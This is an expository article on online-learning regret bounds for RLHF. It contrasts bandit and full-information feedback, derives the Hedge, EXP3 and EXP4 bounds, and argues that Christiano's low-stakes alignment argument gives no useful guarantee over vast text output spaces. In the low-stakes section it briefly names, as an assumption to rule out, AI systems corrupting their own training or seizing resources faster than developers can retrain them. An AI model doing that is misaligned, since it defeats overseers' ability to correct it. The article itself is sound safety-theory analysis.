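# Bandit and Full-Information Feedback for Language Models: Which Regret Bounds Survive a Vast Output Space

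## Training from scores, and what regret measures

In reinforcement learning, one stage of training a language model, the model writes an answer to a prompt, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score covers only the answer the model wrote. Online learning theory, the mathematical study of learners that must act while they are still learning, calls this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler learns only what the pulled lever paid. The theory's central results are regret bounds, which limit how much less total reward a learner earns than it would have earned by following some good policy from the start.

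These bounds matter to AI safety because of an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2021. If no small number of an AI system's decisions can do much harm, he argued, developers can keep the total harm small by repeatedly retraining the system on its own recent behaviour. The argument relies on a regret bound to limit the total harm, but the general bounds for bandit feedback get worse as the number of possible actions grows, and a language model's possible actions are all the texts it could write.

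### One round of training

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete text $y$ in reply to a prompt $x$ is the product of the step probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

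One can treat the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives each complete text a probability for each prompt. A complete text is an *output*, and $K$ is the number of possible outputs. $K$ is finite as long as texts have a maximum length. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) puts it at about $10^{94}$ for a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000.

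The best-known recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts the overseer's score for any output. The reinforcement learning ran on 31,000 further prompts without human labels. In each round, the model receives a prompt and samples an output, the reward model returns a number, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, and the episode ends. The team could then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model and repeat the cycle.

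The adjustment has a simple form. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, builds his account of the algorithms around an expression that, for a whole output, reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, the gradient is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable, and $\Psi$ measures how good $y$ was. Many implementations set $\Psi$ to the score minus a baseline, such as the average score of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. If four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, each correct answer gets $\Psi = 1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and each wrong one gets $-\tfrac23$. An answer that the model did not sample contributes no term. Its probability may still change because all outputs share the same weights, but that change does not depend on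 the answer's own score.

Human judgments often arrive as comparisons, and the *Bradley-Terry model* turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward $r^\star(x,y)$ and that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^\star(x,y)-r^\star(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training a reward model then means finding the function $r$ that makes people's actual choices most probable. Only differences in reward matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Assuming that people's choices follow these probabilities is still a strong assumption. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, lists several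 ways in which real preferences violate it: they drift during labelling, they depend on framing, and with complex material they can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Training starts from a model that can already write. Trainers keep a frozen copy of it, called the *reference model* or base model and written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For InstructGPT, it was the version of GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors. Classical reinforcement learning has no comparable model because, as Lambert points out, its policy starts from random weights. Most of the $10^{94}$ strings in the translation example are gibberish, and a decent reference model already assigns them almost no probability.

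*KL regularization* keeps the trained policy close to that reference. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average, over outputs sampled from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ shifts toward outputs that are improbable under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Training then maximizes

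$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the price of drifting. Some theory papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, so that a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. The InstructGPT team used the penalty to stop the model from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model. Practice has since moved: Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models switch it off entirely, which is awkward for any theorem that assumes it.

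### Why theorists call it a contextual bandit

A *contextual bandit* is a repeated game. In each round, the learner sees a context, picks one action (or "arm") and receives a reward for that action. Its choice does not affect the next context. RLHF fits this definition almost exactly. The prompt is the context, the complete output is the action, and the reward is for the output as a whole. Trainers draw prompts from a dataset, so the answer to one prompt does not determine the next.

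Treating an answer as hundreds of decisions, one for each token, rather than as a single decision doesn't change how much feedback a learner needs, as Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning can model these decisions with states and transitions, and some algorithms do work at the level of tokens. But the state after a token is just the old text with that token appended, so the transitions are already known and the learner only has to learn about the reward. The equivalence is less secure for agents that run code or browse the web, because they also receive text the model didn't write, such as the contents of a web page.

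Feedback from comparisons needs a slightly different bandit model. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a contextual *dueling* bandit, in which the learner shows a person two outputs and finds out which one they preferred. The feedback still covers only those two outputs.

### Bandit and full-information feedback

Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, uses much richer feedback. Suppose the training text reads "water boils at 100" and the next token is "degrees". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "degrees". Because the text contains the right token, the trainer also knows, without trying them, that "metres", "dollars" and every other token in the vocabulary would have been wrong.

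Pretraining provides *full-information feedback*, in which the learner can work out the reward of every possible action after each round, including those it did not take. Under *bandit feedback*, it gets only the reward of the action it took. The full information in pretraining is about how well the model predicts a given text, not about an overseer's opinion of an answer. Full information about the overseer's opinion would require a grade for every text the model could have written.

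Researchers in machine translation encountered this contrast before RLHF became common. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) describes the standard procedure, which compares a system's output with a human translation. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) hid the human translation from the learner and gave it only a score for the one translation it had produced, and the system still improved. Nguyen and colleagues explained that computing the exact gradient would require a rating for every possible translation, so their algorithm estimates the gradient from a single sampled translation.

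Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates how little information this signal carries. Supervised training supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while one episode of reinforcement learning supplies a roughly constant amount however long the answer is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions each, with 16 answers per question. That makes 5.3 million episodes, or 5.3 million bits at one bit per episode. The one-bit figure is an assumption, but it fits the company's experiments on maths problems, where training a tiny add-on to the weights did as well as training all of them.

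Reinforcement learning nonetheless works, even though a single pass-or-fail score may now arrive only after hundreds of thousands of tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from this puzzle. Part of the explanation is presumably structure that the most general bandit theorems don't use: similar texts tend to earn similar scores, and the reference model already gives most nonsense very little probability.

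### Regret, worked through

Suppose there are one prompt, three possible outputs and four rounds. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and may change from round to round, for example because different people rate the outputs.

| Round | A | B | C | Learner samples | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | C | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | B | 0.8 |
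| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | B | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | | 2.1 |

*Regret* is the total reward of a chosen *comparator* minus the total reward of the learner. With $y_t$ for the learner's output in round $t$, $r_t$ for that round's rewards and $\pi^\star$ for the comparator,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t(\pi^\star)-r_t(y_t)\big)$$

The learner's regret is $3.0-2.1=0.9$ against the policy "always B". It is $-0.1$ against "always C", so the learner did slightly better than that policy. It is 1.2 against a clairvoyant who picks the best output in every round, for a total of 3.3. A regret figure therefore means little without a named comparator, and a learner can have low regret against a class of bad policies while performing badly itself. For text, the comparator is usually the best policy in some stated class.

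A learner with full information sees all twelve scores, while one with bandit feedback sees only the four in the last column and so cannot compute its own regret. After round 2, the bandit learner has seen A earn 0.2 and C earn 0.5. If it had chosen C from then on, it would have finished with a total score of 1.7 and a regret of 1.3 against "always B", and nothing in its data would have revealed the mistake. The only protection is *exploration*, which means sampling outputs that do not look best so far.

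A useful bound is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. A bound of $2\sqrt T$ allows a regret of 20 over 100 rounds (0.2 per round) and 200 over 10,000 rounds (0.02 per round). But a sublinear bound may guarantee nothing over a short run. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed $T$, so a bound of 6 over four rounds is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out. A bound of $c\sqrt T$ stays vacuous until $T$ exceeds $c^2$, which is a million rounds when $c=1{,}000$.

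Two other quantities are also called regret in the literature on language models. Foster and colleagues measure only how far the *final* policy falls short of the best one on the KL-regularized objective $J_\beta$, ignoring the learner's performance during training. Liu and colleagues tie the choice of measure to the use case. Only the finished model matters when a developer pays annotators, but when a live product learns from its users, every answer matters, so the right measure is regret summed over all rounds. This cumulative regret is the measure to use in an argument about total harm in deployment.

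### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In Christiano's *low-stakes setting*, people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only its average behaviour over long periods counts. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources faster than developers can retrain them. He proposed it to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good training objective, from the problem of making systems robust on inputs they have never met. (A later safety case for training AI systems through debate leans on the same setting.)

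Formally, the system receives inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$ and produces outputs $y_1,\dots,y_T$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves in an aligned way from then on. A single decision can change this utility by at most $\rho$, so $U_t(y)-U_t(y')\le\rho$ for all $t$, $y$ and $y'$. Retraining takes $k$ steps, so the model that decides at step $t+k$ has trained on all data up to step $t$. The goal is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt T)$ of what an aligned model would have achieved.

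Suppose a bad decision costs at most \$10 and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind. Over 100 million decisions, the worst possible loss is \$1 billion, and the target, with a constant of 1, is $10\times1{,}000\times10{,}000$ dollars, or \$100 million. Over one million decisions, the target and the worst possible loss are both \$10 million, so the bound is vacuous. A delay of $k$ decisions is enough by itself to keep the bound vacuous for the first $k^2$ decisions.

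Christiano's argument that training can reach the target goes through the case $k=1$. Write $y_t^\star$ for the output of an aligned model at step $t$. Then $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^\star)=U_t(y_t)$, because both sides describe the same history: the system did $y_t$ and was aligned from then on. Summing over all steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$U_0(y_0^\star)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^\star)-U_t(y_t)\big)$$

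The left side is the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the system actually produced. The right side is regret, with the aligned model as comparator, so total harm equals regret. $U_t$ includes the long-run effects of each decision, which is how the argument accounts for decisions that change later inputs. Suppose developers have a perfect objective and train online by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, on unbiased estimates of the expected $U_t$. If the loss is convex and the comparator is fixed, known theorems give regret of order $\rho k\sqrt T$.

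Christiano marks both of those conditions as heuristic. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but a neural network's loss is not convex. He replies that poor optimization handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparator is the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This is reasonable, but it replaces a theorem with an expectation about how neural networks train. Christiano acknowledged this, saying that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory and that he would revise his view if others were not.

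The comparator also changes, because the aligned model has to keep pace with a system that keeps improving. He thought similar methods would give bounds against the best modified version of the current model. Failing that, he would accept a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, although he expected that bound to be harder to get. He granted that nobody can compute the perfect objective, $U_t$, because some consequences take years to show, and he settled for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation.

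Apart from these caveats, the feedback itself can produce very noisy estimates. The argument requires an unbiased estimate, and one scored sample is enough to supply it. Suppose the model produces a certain output with probability 0.01 and the overseer would score it 0.8. Estimate its value as $0.8/0.01=80$ in the rounds when the model samples it and as 0 in all other rounds. The average is exactly 0.8, but each individual estimate is far off. Christiano assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore, but he does not say how often or over which outputs. The guarantee for gradient descent contains a factor for the size of such estimates, which the $O(\cdot)$ notation drops. In the general theory of bandits, that factor grows with $K$. The argument therefore leaves open how large the constant in front of $\sqrt T$ is when an overseer scores only the outputs that the model wrote.

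## Why the general bandit bound says nothing about text

The size of that constant depends on how many of each round's scores the learner sees. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that writes outputs exactly 100 tokens long has $K=100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}$ possible outputs, and $\ln K$ is about 1,151. Suppose for now that the prompt never changes, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the comparator is the single output with the highest total score. The algebra is easier with losses, where the loss $\ell_{t,i}$ of output $i$ in round $t$ is one minus its score, and regret is the same either way.

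### With full information, K enters through its logarithm

Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, gives each output a weight, which starts at 1. In each round it samples an output with probability $p_{t,i}$ proportional to its weight, sees all $K$ losses, and shrinks every weight accordingly:

$$w_{t+1,i}=w_{t,i}\,e^{-\lambda \ell_{t,i}}$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ controls how strongly one round's losses change the weights. To bound the regret, follow the total weight $W_t$, which starts at $K$. Each round multiplies it by $\sum_i p_{t,i}e^{-\lambda\ell_{t,i}}$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, caps this factor at $\exp(-\lambda\,p_t\!\cdot\!\ell_t+\lambda^2/8)$, where $p_t\!\cdot\!\ell_t$ is the learner's expected loss in that round. If $L$ is the learner's total expected loss and $L^\star$ is the total loss of the best output,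 then

$$e^{-\lambda L^\star}\;\le\; W_{T+1}\;\le\; K\,e^{-\lambda L+\lambda^2T/8}$$

The left inequality holds because the total weight is at least the weight of the best output. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$L-L^\star\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda T}{8}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}\qquad\text{for }\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln K}{T}}$$

The logarithm appears because the weights shrink by multiplication. The best output starts with a $10^{-500}$ share of the total weight. Its weight equals that of all the other outputs combined once each of them has accumulated about $1{,}151/\lambda$ more loss than the best output.

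In the example, the bound stops being vacuous after 576 rounds and guarantees average regret below 0.05 after about 230,000. Nobody could store $10^{500}$ weights, so this is a claim about how much feedback a learner needs if computation is unlimited. The bound is close to the best possible. If every score were a fair coin flip, any learner would expect a total of $T/2$, while the luckiest of the $K$ outputs would score about $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ more, provided $T$ is much larger than $\ln K$.

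### Hiding one good output

Now suppose the learner sees only the score of the output it sampled. One output out of the $10^{500}$ always scores 1 and all others score 0, like a password. With full information, the learner would find it after one round. Under bandit feedback, each wrong guess eliminates only one output, so if nothing hints at where the password is, the chance of having found it after $T$ rounds is at most $T/K$. The 5.3 million training episodes of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would cover about one output in $2\times10^{493}$. Regret over such a run would be almost $T$, the maximum.

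A learner that finds the password has no further regret, so the total in this example never exceeds $K$. Noisy scores make the problem last longer. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) uses an example in which one good output, chosen at random, scores 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, while every other output scores 1 with probability $\tfrac12$.

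The average score over $n$ samples of an output varies by chance by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting an advantage of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. But $T$ rounds spread over $K$ outputs provide only $T/K$ samples of each. If $\varepsilon$ is a small multiple of $\sqrt{K/T}$, the learner can't reliably tell which output is best. It then misses the best output in most rounds and loses $\varepsilon$ each time, so its regret is of order $\varepsilon T$, which is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

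Their proof makes this precise by comparing the biased world with one in which every output is a fair coin. In the fair world, the average output receives $T/K$ samples. Biasing one output can change the learner's behaviour only through the rounds in which it samples that output. Averaged over the choice of the good output, the expected number of times the learner samples it is therefore at most

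$$\frac TK+\frac T2\sqrt{-\frac TK\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)}$$

With $K=10^{500}$, a million rounds and $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, this number is practically zero, and the learner loses 0.25 per round. Setting $\varepsilon=\tfrac14\min\{\sqrt{K/T},1\}$ gives a bound for all $K\ge2$ and all $T$: for every algorithm there are reward distributions on which its expected regret is at least

$$\frac1{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}$$

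For any $T$ up to $K$, average regret is therefore at least 0.05, the level that Hedge gets below after 230,000 rounds.

| Rounds $T$ | Average regret under full information, at most | Average regret under bandit feedback in the worst case, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 230,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5.3 million | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| $10^{500}$ | $2\times10^{-249}$ | 0.05 |
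| $10^{502}$ | $2\times10^{-250}$ | 0.005 |

A better-behaved overseer would not help, since the scores in this construction are already independent coin flips with fixed odds. Statisticians have proved bounds for such scores that grow only like $\ln T$. Auer and colleagues explain that these are consistent with their own bound because they fix the odds first and then let $T$ grow, whereas the odds in this construction depend on $K$ and $T$. The constants in the $\ln T$ bounds also include the regret from trying every output. UCB, a well-known algorithm with such a bound, samples whichever output could still plausibly be the best. In the version that Orabona (2019) presents in *Online Learning*, untried outputs come first, so the learner spends its first $10^{500}$ rounds trying each output once.

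Sampling several answers per prompt, as trainers usually do, does not help much either. With 16 answers per round, trying every possible password takes a sixteenth as many rounds, which is still about $6\times10^{498}$.

### Where the factor of K enters the proof

A learner with bandit feedback can still run Hedge if it estimates the losses it does not see. Auer and colleagues call the resulting algorithm EXP3. It uses the importance-weighted estimate from the end of the previous section, which divides the observed loss by the probability of sampling that output:

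$$\hat\ell_{t,i}=\begin{cases}\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i}&\text{if the learner sampled } i\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average of $\hat\ell_{t,i}$ is $p_{t,i}\cdot\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i}=\ell_{t,i}$, so the estimate is unbiased. The average of its square is $\ell_{t,i}^2/p_{t,i}$, which is huge for an improbable output. Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies because the estimates can exceed 1. The inequality $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for all $x\ge0$, can take its place. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives, in expectation,

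$$L-L^\star\;\le\;\frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda2\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i=1}^K p_{t,i}\,\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2}$$

If the learner knew the true losses, the inner sum would be a weighted average of numbers no larger than 1, so it would be at most 1. With estimated losses, its expectation is

$$\sum_{i=1}^K p_{t,i}\cdot\frac{\ell_{t,i}^2}{p_{t,i}}=\sum_{i=1}^K\ell_{t,i}^2\;\le\;K$$

The probabilities cancel in the sum. Suppose there are four outputs, each with a loss of 1, and the learner samples them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.09 and 0.01. Their loss estimates when sampled are about 1.4, 5, 11 and 100, but each output adds exactly 1 to the sum. Making an output rarer raises its estimate by the same factor, so the sum is no smaller for a model that already avoids gibberish.

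With the best choice of $\lambda$, the regret bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ for true losses and $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ for estimated losses. The second is the bound that Orabona proves for EXP3. Bandit feedback thus increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt K$, or $10^{250}$ in the example. The same book presents a refinement, Tsallis-INF, that removes the logarithm and matches the lower bound up to a constant. The $\sqrt K$ remains because the lower bound also contains it.

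The original version of EXP3 explores by choosing uniformly among all outputs with probability $\gamma$, and the general theorem sets $\gamma=\min\{1,\sqrt{K\ln K/((e-1)T)}\}$. When $K=10^{500}$, this gives $\gamma=1$ for every run shorter than about $7\times10^{502}$ rounds, so the model would emit random tokens for as long as anyone could run it.

Christiano's low-stakes argument relies on this kind of estimate. The two conditions he marks as heuristic, a convex loss and a fixed comparator, hold exactly here. The policy is a list of $K$ probabilities, the expected loss is linear in them, and therefore convex, and the best output stays the same. The general guarantee still grows as $\sqrt T$, but it becomes of order $\rho\sqrt{KT}$, where $\rho$ is the largest loss one decision can cause.

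Suppose again that a bad decision costs at most \$10, but that we retrain after every decision. Over 100 million decisions, the target of $\rho\sqrt T$ is \$100,000, and the worst possible loss is \$1 billion. Multiplying the target by $\sqrt K$ gives $10^{255}$ dollars. A sharper analysis couldn't make the general guarantee useful, because the lower bound means that, for any learner, some scores make it lose at least \$50 million.

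Trainers don't see updates of size $10^{300}$ when they run policy gradients, even though $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$ still divides by the probability. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per output, the probability cancels and every update is small. But the average update to an output's number is then $\pi(y)$ times the difference between its score and the current average score. An output with probability $10^{-300}$ that beats the average by 0.5 receives an average update of $5\times10^{-301}$. So in this case the difficulty appears as a missing signal, and the training curve can look stable while the model learns nothing about almost all of its possible outputs.

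All of these bounds are for regret averaged over many hypothetical runs, but a developer gets only one run. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the analysis works because the very large estimates are correspondingly rare. These estimates still make individual runs unreliable. Even for a small, fixed $K$, Auer and colleagues find that the regret of EXP3 can reach order $T^{3/4}$ in an unlucky run. At 100 million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ is one million, while $\sqrt T$ is 10,000. Their modified algorithm, Exp3.P, adds a bonus for outputs that it samples rarely, which brings regret back to order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT/\delta)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. This kind of guarantee is more relevant to an argument about total harm, but it still contains the factor $\sqrt K$.

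### Counting bits

A shorter argument leads to a similar conclusion. Identifying one of $10^{500}$ outputs takes $\log_2 10^{500}\approx1{,}661$ bits, and a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, so any learner needs at least 1,661 scores to find a particular output. A score with 1,024 levels carries up to 10 bits, which lowers the minimum to 167.

This count of rounds is far too low. An answer carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely. The learner in the password problem can't ask whether the password lies in one half of all possible texts. It can only ask about one text at a time, and the chance of a yes is $10^{-500}$, so each answer carries about $1.7\times10^{-497}$ bits on average. Dividing 1,661 by that number gives roughly $10^{500}$ rounds, which agrees with the search argument.

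Recent writing on language models mostly uses the generous version to estimate efficiency rather than regret. Thinking Machines calculate that reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised training when answers run to thousands of tokens. One of their experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 sampled answers each. At one bit per answer, that is at most 32 bits per problem, less than 2% of the bits needed to identify a 100-token text. For pretraining, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's weights can hold about 3 bits for each token of its training data. The comparison between reinforcement learning and pretraining is rough, since it counts the bits a signal could carry and gives little indication of how many a model uses.

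*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count but disputes what people infer from it. Its author observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps. He argues that this happens because pretraining uses its many bits to predict every token, most of which have little to do with succeeding at the task, whereas a score concerns only success. He concedes that few bits are enough only when the model is already close. He thinks reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and says developers now train models on examples of the desired behaviour first so that some attempts succeed. He calls the essay speculative, and it reports no experiment that tests his explanation against others.

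Starting close reduces the number of samples the learner needs. If the reference model already passes one time in eight, picking out its passing answers takes $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and each score carries about 0.54 bits. If it passes one time in a thousand, the task takes about 10 bits, but each score carries only 0.011 bits, so the learner needs on the order of a thousand samples. In both cases, the number of samples depends on how often the model succeeds and not on $K$.

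### Scores that reveal nothing about other outputs

The lower bound holds for the worst assignment of rewards, in which the score of one output gives no information about the score of any other. A learner that knows the score of a 100-token text then knows nothing about the scores of the about ten million texts that differ from it in a single token. Human graders usually give similar scores to two answers that differ by a comma, so the theorem doesn't show that reinforcement learning on text must fail. It does rule out a sublinear regret guarantee that holds for all possible rewards and depends on $K$ only through its logarithm. Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, prove a lower bound of the same order for a learner that receives verbal descriptions instead of scores, and also conclude that structural assumptions are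 necessary.

With the right structure, a bandit bound can become informative after far fewer rounds. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) considers a learner that chooses a point in a $d$-dimensional cube and incurs a loss that is linear in its coordinates. The best achievable regret is then of order $d\sqrt T$ under bandit feedback and $\sqrt{dT}$ under full information. A cube with 1,661 dimensions has about $10^{500}$ corners, as many as there are outputs in the example. Ignoring constants, the bandit bound becomes informative after $d^2$ rounds, or about 2.8 million, because each score gives information about every corner.

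Even with full information, a learner facing changing prompts needs some structure that lets it carry what it learns from one prompt to the next. Suppose $n$ prompts come up equally often, and knowing the best answer to one doesn't help find the best answer to another. Running a separate copy of Hedge for each prompt gives a total regret of at most $\sqrt{nT\ln K/2}$. If no prompt repeats, then $n=T$, and the bound is 24 times the worst possible loss.

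How much structure the rewards for text have depends on the task. A grader's opinion of an essay changes gradually as the wording changes. But a program that fails all its tests because of one wrong character scores zero, as do nearly all programs that differ from it slightly, so a learner can infer little from those scores about which character to change.

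## Competing with a finite set of candidate policies

A developer can remove $K$ from the bound by choosing a less ambitious comparator. For example, a developer with 64 versions of a model may aim only to do about as well as the best one, even if better texts exist that none of them would write. Christiano's 2015 post *Online guarantees and AI control* distinguishes two cases. If the developer can evaluate a policy *off-policy*, meaning from data that other policies produced, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies in the comparison class. If the only way to evaluate a policy is to let it act, regret generally grows linearly with that number.

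Suppose every output either passes or fails, and one of the 64 policies always passes. If the learner can check all 64 policies in every round, it follows a random one among those that have never failed. When a fraction $f$ of the remaining policies fail in a round, the learner fails with probability $f$, and the logarithm of the number remaining drops by $-\ln(1-f)$, which is at least $f$. That logarithm starts at $\ln 64\approx4.2$, so the expected total number of failures is at most 4.2. If the learner can check only the policy it followed, and no two policies ever write the same text, each failure eliminates only one policy. The expected number of failures before it finds the policy that always passes is then about 32.

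Language models can fall between these cases, because one scored text gives some information about every policy that might have written it.

### How EXP4 uses one score for many policies

EXP4, which Auer and colleagues published alongside EXP3, exploits this. It starts with $N$ fixed policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, called experts in the literature, and gives each a weight. The table shows one round with three policies and four possible outputs.

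| | Share of weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted mixture | | 0.525 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Highest probability | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The learner picks a policy according to the weights and lets it write, which amounts to sampling from the mixture. Say the output is B, with a loss of 0.8. The learner then estimates the loss of *every* policy, by the formula that Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024) give in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*:

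$$\hat\ell_{t,i}=\frac{\pi_i(y_t\mid x_t)}{\sum_j q_{t,j}\,\pi_j(y_t\mid x_t)}\;\ell_t(y_t)$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ is policy $j$'s share of the weight. The denominator is 0.2, so the estimates are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4. They again use importance weighting, applied to policies rather than outputs, and each is correct on average. The learner then multiplies each policy's weight by $e^{-\lambda\hat\ell_{t,i}}$, as in Hedge. Policy 2 loses the most weight because it was the most likely to write B.

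With language models, the numerator is easy to compute because a checkpoint needs only one pass over a finished text to compute the text's probability, even if another checkpoint wrote it. Each round therefore takes $N$ passes but only one score from the overseer.

Auer and colleagues proved that EXP4's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ for any losses and any policy recommendations. The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, as Christiano's first case requires, but it still depends on $K$. Later work improved $\ln N$ to $\ln(N/K)$, and Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that no algorithm can do better in general when $N\ge K$.

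Their proof shows why the two factors multiply. The adversary arranges the outputs in about $K/2$ pairs and assigns each pair its own group of policies, which recommend only those two outputs. Exactly one output in each pair is correct in every round, so sampling either one gives the learner full information about that pair. All policies guess at random except one, which is right with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Finding out whether a group of $n$ policies contains the good one takes on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The learner has to do this pair by pair, because the adversary keeps a group's advice fixed until the learner returns to it. The search takes about $K\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and setting that equal to $T$ gives regret $\varepsilon T$ of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$.

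When there are fewer policies than outputs, the best possible regret rate is $\sqrt{NT}$. A learner can achieve it without looking at the texts, by treating each policy as one arm of an ordinary bandit.

### Disagreement takes the place of K

Both rates assume the worst possible advice. Policies that mostly agree should be easier to compare, and McMahan and Streeter (2009), in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, replaced $K$ with a measure of how far they disagree:

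$$S=\sum_y\max_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

In the table, $S=0.7+0.3+0.2+0.6=1.8$. If all policies are identical, $S=1$. If each policy is deterministic, $S$ is the number of different texts they write. Each maximum is at most 1, so $S\le K$. Each maximum is also at most the sum over policies, and these sums total $N$, so $S\le N$.

$S$ appears at the step where $K$ entered the proof for EXP3. The troublesome term was the average squared loss estimate. For EXP4 its expectation is at most

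$$\sum_y\frac{\sum_i q_i\,\pi_i(y)^2}{\sum_j q_j\,\pi_j(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y\max_i\pi_i(y)=S$$

because pulling the largest $\pi_i(y)$ out of the numerator leaves exactly the denominator. The rest of the argument is unchanged and gives a regret of at most $\sqrt{2ST\ln N}$, where $S$ is its largest value over the rounds.

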